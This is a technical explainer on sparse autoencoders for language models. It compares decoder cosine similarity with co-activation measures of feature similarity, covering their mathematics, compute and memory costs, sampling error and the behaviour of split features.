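# Cheap measures of feature similarity in sparse autoencoders: decoder cosine against co-activation

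## What an SAE feature is and how two features can be compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned set. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or a string of DNA letters. An SAE can have a hundred thousand features or more, so people who work with SAEs need to know which features are alike. They can compare the features' decoder vectors, which are part of the SAE's weights, or compare how the features fire over a body of text, which requires running the language model on that text. Comparing weights takes so much less compute that people often use it as a proxy for comparing firing. Whether this is justified depends on how closely the two kinds of similarity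 agree.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as a vector of numbers, called the activation. In OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, the vector that passes from layer to layer has 768 entries. The network's individual units, called neurons, rarely have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the model stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the activation space, and that this works because only a few properties are present at any one time. SAEs are meant to recover those directions.

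Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ entries. The encoder turns it into $m$ numbers, one for each feature, where $m$ is the width of the SAE and usually exceeds $n$:

$$h(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ a vector of offsets, and $\sigma$ an activation function that sets most of the results to zero and leaves none of them negative. The number $h_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$ on that token, and the feature fires when the number is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

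$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j(x)\,d_j$$

The decoder vector of feature $j$ is $d_j$, the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. These two equations have hardly changed since 2023, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses them.

Training minimises a loss with two terms that pull against each other:

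$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |h_j(x)|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, penalises feature activations, so a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

The classic choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes the main alternatives. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, so whether a feature fires depends on the other features' values as well as on its own weights. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens during training and switches to a fixed threshold afterwards. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on one token. In the eight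 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while the width grew from 768 to 98,304. The average feature in the widest SAE therefore fires on fewer than one token in two thousand.

Multiplying a feature's encoder weights and offset by 10 and dividing its decoder vector by 10 leaves a ReLU SAE's reconstruction exactly the same. The reverse scaling also preserves the reconstruction, but it shrinks the activations and therefore the penalty in the loss. *Aligned Training* (2026) lists two remedies: holding every decoder vector at length 1, or weighting the penalty by the decoder vector's length. Either way, the absolute size of an activation is partly a matter of convention, so a good similarity measure should not depend on it.

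### When a feature fires and what it adds

The encoder determines when a feature fires and how strongly, and the decoder vector determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature as the pair $(h_j, d_j)$ of activation function and decoder vector, which contributes $h_j(x)\,d_j$ to the reconstruction on input $x$. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the rows of the encoder matrix as detectors.

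A feature's detector can differ from its decoder vector. Projecting an activation onto a decoder vector reliably measures how much of that feature is present only if all the decoder vectors are at right angles, which is impossible in an SAE with more features than dimensions. For example, suppose two features in a plane have decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the second is present, at strength 1. The dot product of the activation with (1, 0) is 0.6, a false reading for the first feature. The dot product with (1, −0.75) is 0 when only the second feature is present and 1 when only the first is, so (1, −0.75) is a better detector for the first feature, even though its cosine with that feature's decoder vector is only 0.8.

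The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda made this argument in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) and measured the gap. In an SAE he trained on a one-layer model, the median cosine between a feature's encoder weights and its decoder vector was 0.5, excluding a large group of very rare features. The cosine varies considerably in newer SAEs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports a mean of about 0.8 across the layers of Google's Gemma-2-9B, with about 0.55 in early layers, and clearly lower values throughout Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

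Decoder cosine is mismatched as a proxy for co-activation similarity, because co-activation depends on when features fire, which the encoder determines, while decoder cosine uses only the decoder weights. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024) compares decoders rather than encoders, following a proposal by Nanda that encoder weights have to suppress interference from other features as well as detect their own, whereas the decoder vector defines a feature's effect downstream. This is a reason to use decoder cosine to compare downstream effects, but not a reason to expect it to track firing.

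### Why researchers compare features

People most often need to compare features when they compare two SAEs. Someone who trains a wider SAE on the same activations wants to know which of its features are new and which refine features in the narrower one. For example, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 (an encoding that turns data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols) in an SAE of width 512, and three in an SAE of width 4,096. They called this feature splitting. People also need to compare features between SAEs that differ only in their random starting point, because a feature that appears in only one may be an accident of training.

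Within a single SAE, near-duplicate features take up room and clutter any list of results, and a group of related features may be easier to study than its individual members. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped the features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2b by how often they fire in the same stretch of text, and one group was active mainly on code and mathematics. Comparing features also helps trace a property through a model. An SAE normally covers one layer, so the features of each layer have to be matched with those of the next.

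### The measures

Decoder cosine is the cosine of the angle between two decoder vectors:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = \frac{d_j \cdot d_k}{\|d_j\|\,\|d_k\|}$$

Decoder cosine ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for the same direction, and it does not depend on the lengths of the vectors. Both vectors must belong to the same space. Two features from separately trained language models have no meaningful decoder cosine, because the axes of one model have no fixed relation to the axes of the other.

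Co-activation similarity is a whole family of measures. The closest relative of decoder cosine is activation cosine, which treats each feature's activations over a corpus as one very long vector and takes the cosine of two such vectors:

$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}}$$

$E$ stands for the average over tokens. Activations are never negative, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Pearson correlation does the same after subtracting each feature's mean:

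$$r(j,k) = \frac{E[h_j h_k] - E[h_j]\,E[h_k]}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(h_j)\,\operatorname{Var}(h_k)}}$$

The other common measures ignore how strongly features fire and only count. Let feature A fire on $a$ tokens out of $N$, feature B on $b$, and both together on $c$. Then:

- Jaccard similarity is $c/(a+b-c)$, the share of all tokens with either feature that have both.
- The overlap coefficient is $c/\min(a,b)$, the share of the rarer feature's firings that coincide with the other's.
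- Binary cosine is $c/\sqrt{ab}$, which is activation cosine with every activation set to 1 or 0.
- The phi coefficient is $(cN-ab)/\sqrt{ab(N-a)(N-b)}$, which is Pearson correlation on the same ones and zeros.

Li and colleagues define most of these, along with the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of tokens on which two features both fire or neither does. This coefficient can be misleading for sparse features. Two features that each fire on 100 tokens out of 10,000, and never on the same one, are both inactive on 9,800 tokens and score 0.98.

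Counting co-activations also requires rules for when a feature is firing and how close together two firings must be. In their main analysis, Li and colleagues counted a feature as firing only when its activation exceeded 1, and counted two features as firing together if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. Using blocks lets them find features that belong to the same kind of document, even if the features never fire on the same token. However, the threshold of 1 depends on scale. Multiplying a feature's activations by 10 and dividing its decoder vector by 10 leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but many more of the activations then exceed the threshold.

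### The original measure in *Towards Monosemanticity*

Later accounts differ on how Bricken and colleagues compared features. Bussmann and Leask describe a "masked activation cosine similarity", which they explain as how much two features co-occur. Leask and colleagues describe unmasked cosine similarity between activations. The original study uses two measures for different purposes.

Bricken and colleagues define activation similarity as the Pearson correlation between two features' activations, computed over 40,960,000 tokens. They used it to match features between two language models trained from different random seeds, where decoder vectors were of no use. For example, the Arabic-script feature in one model has a correlation of 0.91 with its counterpart in the other.

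Their study of feature splitting used masked cosine similarity. For each pair of features, they computed the cosine similarity of the two features' activations over only the tokens where the first feature fires, did the same for the tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger value. They linked two features when this value exceeded about 0.4, a cutoff they chose to keep the graph small enough to look at.

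Restricting the data to tokens where B fires leaves the numerator of the cosine and B's length unchanged, but it reduces A's length, because A's firings elsewhere drop out. A broad feature is therefore not penalized for its breadth. If activations are binary, the masked cosine is the square root of the overlap coefficient, so a link at 0.4 requires only 16% of the rarer feature's firings to coincide with the other's. This suits a search for broad features that have split into narrow ones, but it makes the measure very different from plain cosine. Bussmann and Leask, and later Leask and colleagues, report that the activation measure agrees well with decoder cosine for similar features, but they describe the measure differently, so it is not certain which formula they compared.

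### Two worked examples

Three cases in a corpus of 10,000 tokens show how much the choice matters. In the first, A and B each fire 100 times, 80 of them together. In the second, A fires 1,000 times and B fires 100 times, and A fires every time B does, as would happen if A responded to mathematical text and B to algebra. In the third, shown in the last column, the firing rates are the same as in the second, but the features are independent and fire together on 10 tokens by chance.

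| Measure | 100 and 100 firings, 80 shared | 1,000 and 100 firings, 100 shared | 1,000 and 100 firings, 10 shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Binary cosine | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Phi | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Overlap | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Masked cosine (on/off firing) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

When the features fire equally often, every measure gives a high score. When B fires only on a subset of the inputs that activate A, the scores range from 0.10 to 1.00 on the same data. No single score is correct, since Jaccard is low because A and B are not the same feature, and overlap is at its maximum because B is a special case of A. At the cut-off of 0.4 that Bricken and colleagues used, the nested pair is linked under the masked cosine but not under the plain cosine.

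How well decoder cosine works as a proxy for co-activation can depend on how co-activation is measured. People tend to speak of co-activation as a single ground truth, but a proxy that tracks phi well may track overlap poorly.

Co-activation similarity also depends on the choice of corpus. Leask and colleagues illustrate feature composition with an imaginary SAE that has features for colours and features for shapes. On data in which nearly every square is blue, that SAE's "blue" and "square" features would look similar by any co-activation measure, but on more varied data they would not. Their decoder cosine would be the same on both datasets because it depends only on the two features.

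### What chance alone produces

A similarity score means little unless we know what score unrelated features would get. For decoder cosine, the simplest baseline is a pair of random directions. The cosine of two random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions averages 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.036 at $n = 768$. A cosine of 0.3 for a single pair is therefore about eight standard deviations above that average. But researchers usually look for the best match among many candidates, which raises the baseline. The best of 768 random vectors will have a cosine of about 0.11 with any given feature.

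Real decoder vectors are less evenly spread than random ones. In a comment under Nanda's post, a reader compared the frequently firing features of his SAE with random vectors in the same 2,048-dimensional space. The variance of the cosines was about 0.002, against 0.0005 for random vectors, so the typical cosine was about twice as large. Li and colleagues likewise find that the decoder vectors of Gemma-2-2b SAEs are spread further along some directions than others, most markedly in the middle layers. The figure of $1/\sqrt{n}$ is therefore a lower bound on the typical cosine, and the spread of cosines among randomly chosen pairs from the SAE in question is a safer baseline.

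For co-activation, the baseline depends on how often the features fire. Two independent features with firing rates $p$ and $q$ fire together on a fraction $pq$ of tokens, which gives a binary cosine of $\sqrt{pq}$. This is 0.01 if each feature fires on 1% of tokens and 0.5 if each fires on half. Activation cosine for independent features is at most $\sqrt{pq}$ and usually somewhat lower, because activations vary in strength. Phi and Pearson correlation have a baseline of zero at every firing rate, which is the best argument for using them when some features are dense. Masked cosine has the most awkward baseline. For independent on/off features it equals the square root of the higher firing rate, so a feature active on more than 16% of tokens would clear the 0.4 cut-off with practically every other feature.

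### False matches and missed pairs

Decoder cosine can fail as a proxy for co-activation in two ways. In a false match, two features have high decoder cosine but low co-activation similarity, so they add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction but on different inputs. In a missed pair, two features have high co-activation similarity but low decoder cosine, so they activate together but add different directions.

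Two of the three base64 features in Bricken and colleagues' SAE of width 4,096 illustrate the false match. One fires mainly on letters within base64 strings and the other mainly on single digits, so the two should rarely fire on the same token. Yet they predict largely the same next tokens, and Bricken and colleagues attribute the closeness of their decoder vectors to this shared effect, though they give no cosine for the pair. Whether the pair counts as a false match depends on the co-activation measure. Li and colleagues count co-firing in blocks of 256 tokens, and by that measure the two features should often co-fire, since a long base64 string contains both letters and digits.

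Nanda's replication appears to contain thousands of feature pairs that fire together but that a search by decoder cosine would miss. About 60% of the 16,384 features in his SAE fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Of these rare features, 97.5% had encoder weights with a cosine above 0.95 with the group's average direction, and 95% fired at once on one input. Their decoder vectors had no common direction. Nanda could not work out what these features responded to. He did not measure their co-activation over a corpus, and he noted that differences in offset could make them fire on somewhat different inputs.

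Whether false matches or missed pairs do more harm depends on the task. When someone uses decoder cosine to delete near-duplicates, each false match removes a distinct feature, while a missed pair only leaves a redundant one in place. Missed pairs do more harm when someone wants to find every feature involved in a given kind of text.

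## What each measure costs to compute

The argument for decoder cosine is mostly that it takes less compute than co-activation, and the saving is easy to work out for a particular SAE. In 2024 Joseph Bloom released twelve SAEs for GPT-2 Small, one for the vector entering each layer, described in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each has 24,576 features and reconstructs activations with 768 entries. The layer 5 SAE has an L0 of 43.6. Suppose someone wants to compare every pair of its features, measuring co-activation on 10 million tokens of text.

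### Operations

We measure computation in multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition), which make up nearly all the work in a neural network. Let $m$ be the width of the SAE, $n$ the number of entries in an activation, $N$ the number of tokens and $P$ the number of parameters in the language model. Once every decoder vector has length 1, the cosine of a pair takes $n$ multiply-adds, so all pairs take $m^2 n$.

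Computing co-activation takes three steps. First, the language model processes the text, at about one multiply-add per parameter per token. Second, the encoder multiplies each activation vector by its whole weight matrix, at $mn$ multiply-adds per token. Third, a program adds the product of each pair of feature activations to a running total for that pair. Only about 44 features fire on a typical token, which makes about 1,900 pairs, and every other pair contributes zero. The program can update the totals for only the active pairs, or it can multiply out the full table of feature activations, including the zeros.

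| Step | Formula | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| All decoder cosines | $m^2 n$ | $4.6 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Running the language model | $PN$ | $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Running the encoder | $mnN$ | $1.9 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Pair totals, active pairs only | $L_0^2 N$ | $1.9 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Pair totals, zeros included | $m^2 N$ | $6.0 \times 10^{15}$ |

These figures are calculated rather than timed. They assume 124 million parameters for GPT-2 Small and leave out attention's comparisons between tokens. Those comparisons add about 2% at a context length of 128 tokens, the length listed for these SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. The figures count each pair in both orders, so a program that counted each pair once could halve every row except the two for running the model and the encoder. The figure for active pairs is somewhat low because tokens with unusually many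 active features contribute a disproportionate number of pairs.

With the efficient way of counting, co-activation takes about 3,000 times as many operations as decoder cosine. Running the language model accounts for 87% of them, and running the encoder accounts for almost all the rest. Counting, the only step that compares features with each other, accounts for about one in 75,000. Later layers don't affect the activations at layer 5, so the model can be stopped there, which reduces the ratio to about 1,200.

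Counting takes about five times as much computation as running the model if the zeros are included. Graphics processors (GPUs) handle large dense products much more efficiently than scattered updates, so the two ways of counting differ less in time than in operations.

The computational advantage of decoder cosine also shrinks as SAEs get wider. Comparing all decoder vectors takes $m^2 n$ operations and encoding the text takes $mnN$, so encoding takes $N/m$ times as much compute. That ratio is about 400 in the worked case, but only 10 for an SAE with a million features and the same amount of text. It excludes the compute needed to run the language model, which grows with the size of the model.

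Few researchers publish run times for comparing features. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compares features in adjacent layers using Bloom's SAEs. It cites run-time constraints as the reason for not using billions of tokens, but gives no run times. Training times give a rough upper limit for the first two steps, because training runs the model and the encoder on every token and also updates the SAE. Bloom trained an SAE of about 25,000 features on 300 million tokens in three hours, or six minutes per 10 million tokens. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 7.91 hours for about 100 million tokens with Llama-3.2-1B on one GPU, or 47 minutes per 10 million. That method includes a backward pass through the language model, which comparing features does not require.

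Computing co-activation for one SAE on a small model probably takes minutes, so there is little reason to use decoder cosine as a proxy. Decoder cosine saves more time when the model is large or there are many SAEs to measure. For example, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the average absolute decoder cosine over all pairs of features to help choose L0, which requires computing it for a series of SAEs.

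### Reusing a run

Running the model and the encoder takes nearly all the compute, so a second co-activation measure adds almost none if the first run's results were saved. Jaccard, overlap and phi all depend on the same four counts. Li and colleagues passed 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b once, recorded which features fired in the same blocks of text, and computed five measures from the resulting table of counts.

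Some measures need more than counts. Activation cosine and Pearson correlation also need the sum of the products $h_j h_k$ for each pair. The masked cosine that Bricken and colleagues used needs another table, which holds the sum of $h_j^2$ over the tokens where feature $k$ fires. Anyone who saves only running totals therefore has to choose the measures in advance. They also have to choose the activation threshold in advance, because changing it would mean counting again. Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as active when it reached at least 20% of its maximum activation, so they needed every feature's maximum before they could count.

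Saving the activations themselves lets researchers make these choices later. A full table for the worked case would have 250 billion entries and take about 1 TB at four bytes each. But nearly all the entries are zero, and a list of the non-zero ones takes 3.5 GB, with four bytes for each feature's number and four for its activation.

Balcells and colleagues worked with all twelve layers and 10 million tokens, or 3 trillion activations. They judged caching these infeasible, so they ran the model on batches of 32 passages of 128 tokens and added each batch to running totals. Bloom's L0 figures sum to about 505 over the twelve layers. If L0 was similar on their text, only about 5 billion of the activations were non-zero, and a list of those would have taken about 40 GB.

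Some researchers save space by dropping weak activations. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) ran 20 million tokens through the small language model Pythia-160M and stored only the 64 strongest features per token to reduce run time. Their SAEs have 100 active features per token, so they left out more than a third of the activations. This matters little for a study of strong effects, but it would distort Jaccard or overlap for features that usually fire weakly.

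The language model's own activations are also worth keeping, because they can be encoded with any other SAE for the same layer without running the model again. They take 31 GB for one layer and 10 million tokens. A single run can supply activations for several layers. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that one pass over 4.72 million tokens is enough for five SAE layers of Gemma-2-2b. *SPARC* (2025), which trains one SAE on several image and text models together, found that training took little compute compared with extracting the models' outputs.

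### Memory

Each measure produces one number for every pair of features. At four bytes per number, the 604 million pairs in the worked case take 2.4 GB, and a million features would take 4 TB. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an SAE with 16 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4, which would take about 1,000 TB.

Decoder cosine doesn't require storing the table, because a program can recompute any cosine from the decoder vectors with 768 multiply-adds. Those vectors occupy 75 MB in the worked case. The program can compare a block of 1,000 features with all the others, keep only the closest few for each, and move on to the next block. Each block takes about 100 MB in the worked case and 4 GB for a million features. *VASAE* (2026) uses this approach to compare SAE features with the vectors for words in a model's vocabulary, so its peak memory depends on the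 block size, not the SAE's width.

Processing features in blocks is less convenient for co-activation than for decoder cosine, because each block has to be computed over all the tokens. Without cached activations, the model has to run again for every block.

Nearest-neighbour search can avoid most of the comparisons. *TENNOR* (2026) describes one technique, locality-sensitive hashing, for a different application. It uses random functions to sort items into buckets so that similar items are more likely to share a bucket, then compares only items that do. For cosine, the function (SimHash) records which side of a random plane a vector lies on. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.9 fall on the same side 86% of the time and two perpendicular vectors half the time, so a series of planes separates close pairs from unrelated ones. MinHash does the same for Jaccard similarity and could work on lists of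 the tokens where each feature fires. It would usually miss nested pairs such as the mathematics and algebra features described earlier, whose Jaccard similarity is only 0.10.

Sparse storage helps when most scores are negligible. Balcells and colleagues computed four measures for roughly 6 billion pairs of features in adjacent layers, which took up about 100 GB. They then set every score below 0.1 to zero. Dropping the weak scores works if only strong relationships matter.

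### How many tokens co-activation needs

Decoder cosine is computed from the decoder weights alone, so it has no sampling error. Co-activation needs enough text for each feature to fire a reasonable number of times. According to Bloom, most features in a good SAE fire on between one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which gives between 100 and 10,000 firings in 10 million tokens. If the rarer feature of a pair fires 100 times and the true overlap is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 0.05, treating the firings as independent. With 2 million tokens, the same feature fires about 20 times and the standard error is 0.11.

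Smaller samples can force researchers to leave out rare features. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) omits features with fewer than 10 activations in a sample of 100,000. The rule removed fewer than 1,000 features in that study, but it excludes any feature that fires less than once in 10,000 tokens, which would include many in the range Bloom describes.

Joint firings are much rarer than single ones. For layers 4 and 5, Balcells and colleagues found that at least 96% of pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens, and 86% in 10 million. They warn that correlations based on fewer than about ten joint firings may be spurious.

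A cut-off of ten joint firings is crude, though, because common features fire together more often by chance. Two independent features that each fire on one token in 1,000 will fire together about ten times in 10 million tokens. If each fires on one token in 100,000, the expected number is 0.001, so even three joint firings would be good evidence that the features are related, although far too few to measure how closely.

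Balcells and colleagues recomputed one set of Pearson correlations with 100 million tokens to check whether 10 million were enough. The average absolute difference was 0.00019, and the entries left undefined because the features never fired together overlapped by 97.7%. They concluded that 10 million tokens were enough. That is probably true for the table as a whole, but the average covers hundreds of millions of pairs, most of them with correlations near zero. The average would have been the same if one pair in a thousand, or some 600,000 pairs, had moved by 0.19 and the rest had not moved at all. Comparing only the pairs with high correlations would be a better check.

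Tokens from the same document are not independent either. A feature for a person's name might fire fifty times in one article and never again, and those fifty firings are closer to one observation than to fifty. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore treat the document as the unit of sampling. They total each document's activations separately, then estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws documents at random with replacement and measures how much the results vary. Once the totals are saved, this requires no further model runs. If a feature never fires in a sample, its activation cosine is undefined because the formula divides by zero, so they flag that sample as invalid.

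### Shortlisting by decoder cosine

One way to combine the measures is to find each feature's nearest neighbours by decoder cosine and then check co-activation only for those pairs. With 32 neighbours per feature, the worked case has about 786,000 pairs to check instead of 604 million. This also saves memory, especially for wide SAEs. With a million features, the 32 million scores would take 128 MB, while scores for all pairs would take 4 TB.

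The saving in computation is much smaller, because the check still requires running the model on all 10 million tokens. The shortlist only reduces the counting, which was already negligible if the program counted only active pairs. Someone interested in a single feature can also skip most of the encoder. With a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, computing the activations of that feature and its 32 neighbours takes $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ multiply-adds instead of $1.9 \times 10^{14}$. This doesn't work with a TopK SAE, because whether a feature fires depends on all the others.

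Shortlisting makes more sense when the second stage itself takes a lot of compute. Leask and colleagues wanted to know how moving features from one SAE to another would affect the reconstruction. Testing every combination was computationally infeasible, so they sorted the features by their highest decoder cosine instead.

The co-activation check removes false matches from the shortlist, but it cannot recover pairs the shortlist missed. Any cut-off above zero can miss pairs, since Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have an activation cosine of 1 and a decoder cosine of 0. The loss can be large in practice. Droste and colleagues looked for cases where two features jointly predict a third in the next layer, and used ablation to test whether one of the two affected the third. In 88.0% of the 38,125 cases with a strong effect, neither feature had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more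 with the third, so a shortlist with that cut-off would have missed them. A cut-off of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1%. These are effects between layers, so the losses could well be different for co-activation within one SAE.

Anyone who has to run the model for the second stage could draw up the shortlist from activations instead. CountSketch, for example, can compress each feature's activations over the whole corpus into, say, 512 running totals by adding each activation, with a random sign, to one of them. If all features use the same signs and the same assignment of tokens to totals, the cosine between two features' totals approximates their activation cosine, with a typical error of about 0.04 for unrelated features. A second pass could then compute the exact activation cosines between each feature and its 32 closest candidates.

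In the worked case, comparing all the sketches would take $3.1 \times 10^{11}$ multiply-adds, fewer than comparing all the decoder vectors. Noise would hide weak relationships, but a pair with high activation cosine would normally reach the shortlist whatever the angle between its decoder vectors. So once the model has run, decoder cosine is no longer the way to choose candidates that needs less computation.

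## What mathematics and toy models say about the link

No general formula converts decoder cosine into activation cosine, or the reverse. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small constructions. In each, a pair of features reconstructs every activation exactly.

In one construction, every activation is $x = zg$, where $g$ is a fixed unit vector and the strength $z$ varies from input to input. Two features share the decoder vector $g$. The first fires with activation $z$ when $z$ is at most 2, and the second does so when $z$ is above 2. Their decoder cosine is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation cosine is 0.

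In the other, every activation has the form $x = z(e_1 + e_2)$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. One feature has decoder vector $e_1$, the other has $e_2$, and both always fire with activation $z$. Their decoder cosine is 0 and their activation cosine is 1.

Values in between are just as easy to produce. We can take any two unit vectors and any two firing patterns, multiply each vector by its pattern, and use the sum as the data. The two features then reconstruct the data exactly, whatever their decoder cosine and activation cosine are.

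The proof takes the firing patterns as given without showing that an encoder could produce them, and a ReLU encoder could not produce those in the first construction. When all activations lie on one line, the input to the ReLU is an affine function of $z$, so a feature's activation cannot rise until $z$ reaches 2 and then drop to zero. Any link between the two measures has to come from limits like this one or from the training objective.

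### Why trained SAEs may still show agreement

The most obvious reason for decoder cosine and co-activation to agree is that encoders partly align with decoders. If each feature's encoder weights pointed along its decoder vector, features with similar decoder vectors would respond to similar inputs. Even then, with encoder vectors of length 1, two features' readings before any threshold could differ by up to $\sqrt{2-2c}$ times the length of the activation, where $c$ is their decoder cosine. At $c = 0.9$ that is 45% of the activation's length, easily enough for one feature to fire and the other not.

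Real alignment is weaker, with typical encoder-decoder cosines between about 0.5 and 0.8 in the SAEs described earlier. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, so in the worst case two features with identical decoder vectors could have encoders 74 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.28. If the alignment is 0.5, the worst case is a cosine of −0.5. If the two encoders depart from the shared decoder vector in unrelated directions, their cosine will be near the square of the alignment, which is 0.64 for an alignment of 0.8 and 0.25 for an alignment of 0.5.

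However, alignment between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors does limit false matches. For an encoder not to respond to another feature at all, it has to be perpendicular to that feature's decoder vector. If the two features' decoder vectors have cosine $c$, the encoder's cosine with its own decoder vector can then be at most $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. At a decoder cosine of 0.95, neither encoder can be perpendicular to the other feature's decoder vector unless its cosine with its own is 0.31 or less. Thresholds relax this limit, because the encoder's response to the other feature only has to stay below the threshold.

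Similar encoders don't guarantee similar decoders either. The rare features in Nanda's replication had nearly the same encoder direction but scattered decoder vectors. A commenter under the post suggested that these features were slowly dying. When a useless feature fires during training, the update to its encoder mostly makes it fire less, while the update to its decoder reduces the damage to the reconstruction. The two updates need not point the same way. Nanda found this explanation persuasive, though the commenter had not tested it by tracking the features through training.

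The sparsity penalty is the other possible source of agreement, since it should discourage using two features where one would do. In the construction with $e_1$ and $e_2$, if the decoder vectors have length 1, the two features incur an L1 penalty proportional to $2z$ on each input, while a single feature pointing along $e_1 + e_2$ would incur one proportional to $1.41z$. Merging them reduces the penalty by 29% and leaves one active feature instead of two, so a pair that co-activates this perfectly but has a cosine of zero is unlikely to remain after training.

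The penalty has no such effect on the false match. In the construction with a single direction, one feature is active on each input and the penalty is proportional to $z$, whether the SAE uses one feature or two. The extra feature's only disadvantage is that it takes up a place in the dictionary. An L1 penalty doesn't even prevent exact duplicates from firing together, because they can split $z$ between them in any proportion without changing the total. TopK is stricter, because a duplicate that fires uses up one of the $k$ places.

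Merging is also less useful when two true features only sometimes occur together. A merged feature would reconstruct either one badly when it appeared alone, so an SAE with limited width may do better to keep them separate. The two features would then have a high activation cosine and a low decoder cosine.

Training can even make the two measures disagree. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) analyses SAEs that use the same unit-length vectors for the encoder and decoder, with no bias. Suppose features $j$ and $k$ are both active and together reconstruct the input exactly. Because their vectors overlap by $c$, the encoder computes $h_j + c\,h_k$ for feature $j$, which is correct only if $c = 0$. The paper shows that, to first order, a small training step on such an input cannot increase the overlap. Features that often fire together should therefore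 end up nearly perpendicular, as missed pairs.

Most SAEs are less restricted than this. A bias can subtract the average of the unwanted term, a shorter encoder vector can shrink it, and an encoder separate from the decoder can point away from the other feature's decoder vector. Costa and Tolooshams trained four families of SAE on Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 features. In the restricted version, the pairs with the largest average product $E[h_j h_k]$ clustered around a decoder cosine of 0. When the SAE had a bias, adjustable encoder lengths or a separate encoder, some of those pairs moved to positive cosines.

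This is modest support for a positive link in ordinary SAEs, which have separate encoders. The average product is large for any two features that fire often and strongly, whether or not they are related, and the experiment gives distributions rather than a correlation between the measures. During training, the total overlap among decoder vectors rose while the overlap weighted by co-activation fell from its peak, so a growing share of the overlap was between features that seldom fired together or did so only weakly.

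### Splitting

The exact values are easy to derive for feature splitting. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model, a parent feature in one SAE has activation $z$. Another SAE replaces it with several children that have the same decoder vector. Each child fires with activation $z$ on its own non-overlapping part of the parent's inputs.

Define a feature's energy as its average squared activation, and let $s$ be the share of the parent's energy that falls on one child's inputs. The average product of parent and child is $s\,E[z^2]$, so their activation cosine is

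$$\rho_{\text{act}} = \frac{s\,E[z^2]}{\sqrt{E[z^2]\cdot s\,E[z^2]}} = \sqrt{s}$$

Children with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have activation cosines of 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45 with the parent. Siblings have an activation cosine of 0 with each other. Every decoder cosine in the family is 1.

Decoder cosine therefore identifies the family perfectly but cannot distinguish a parent from a sibling or a large child from a small one. Activation cosine can do both, but it makes small children easy to overlook. A cut-off of 0.5 excludes every child with less than a quarter of the parent's energy, so it would miss all the children of a feature that split into five equal parts. In a complete split, the squared activation cosines between the parent and its children add up to 1, so their sum shows whether any children are missing. If the squares for the suspected children add up to 0.6, 40% of the parent's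 energy is unexplained.

The share is the child's fraction of the parent's energy, not of its firings. A child that fires on 10% of the parent's tokens, but three times as strongly as its siblings, has half the energy. Its activation cosine with the parent is 0.71, while its binary cosine is 0.32. If the child splits again, the activation cosine between the original parent and a grandchild is the product of the cosines at the two steps. Each split therefore lowers the activation cosine with the original parent, while the decoder cosine stays at 1.

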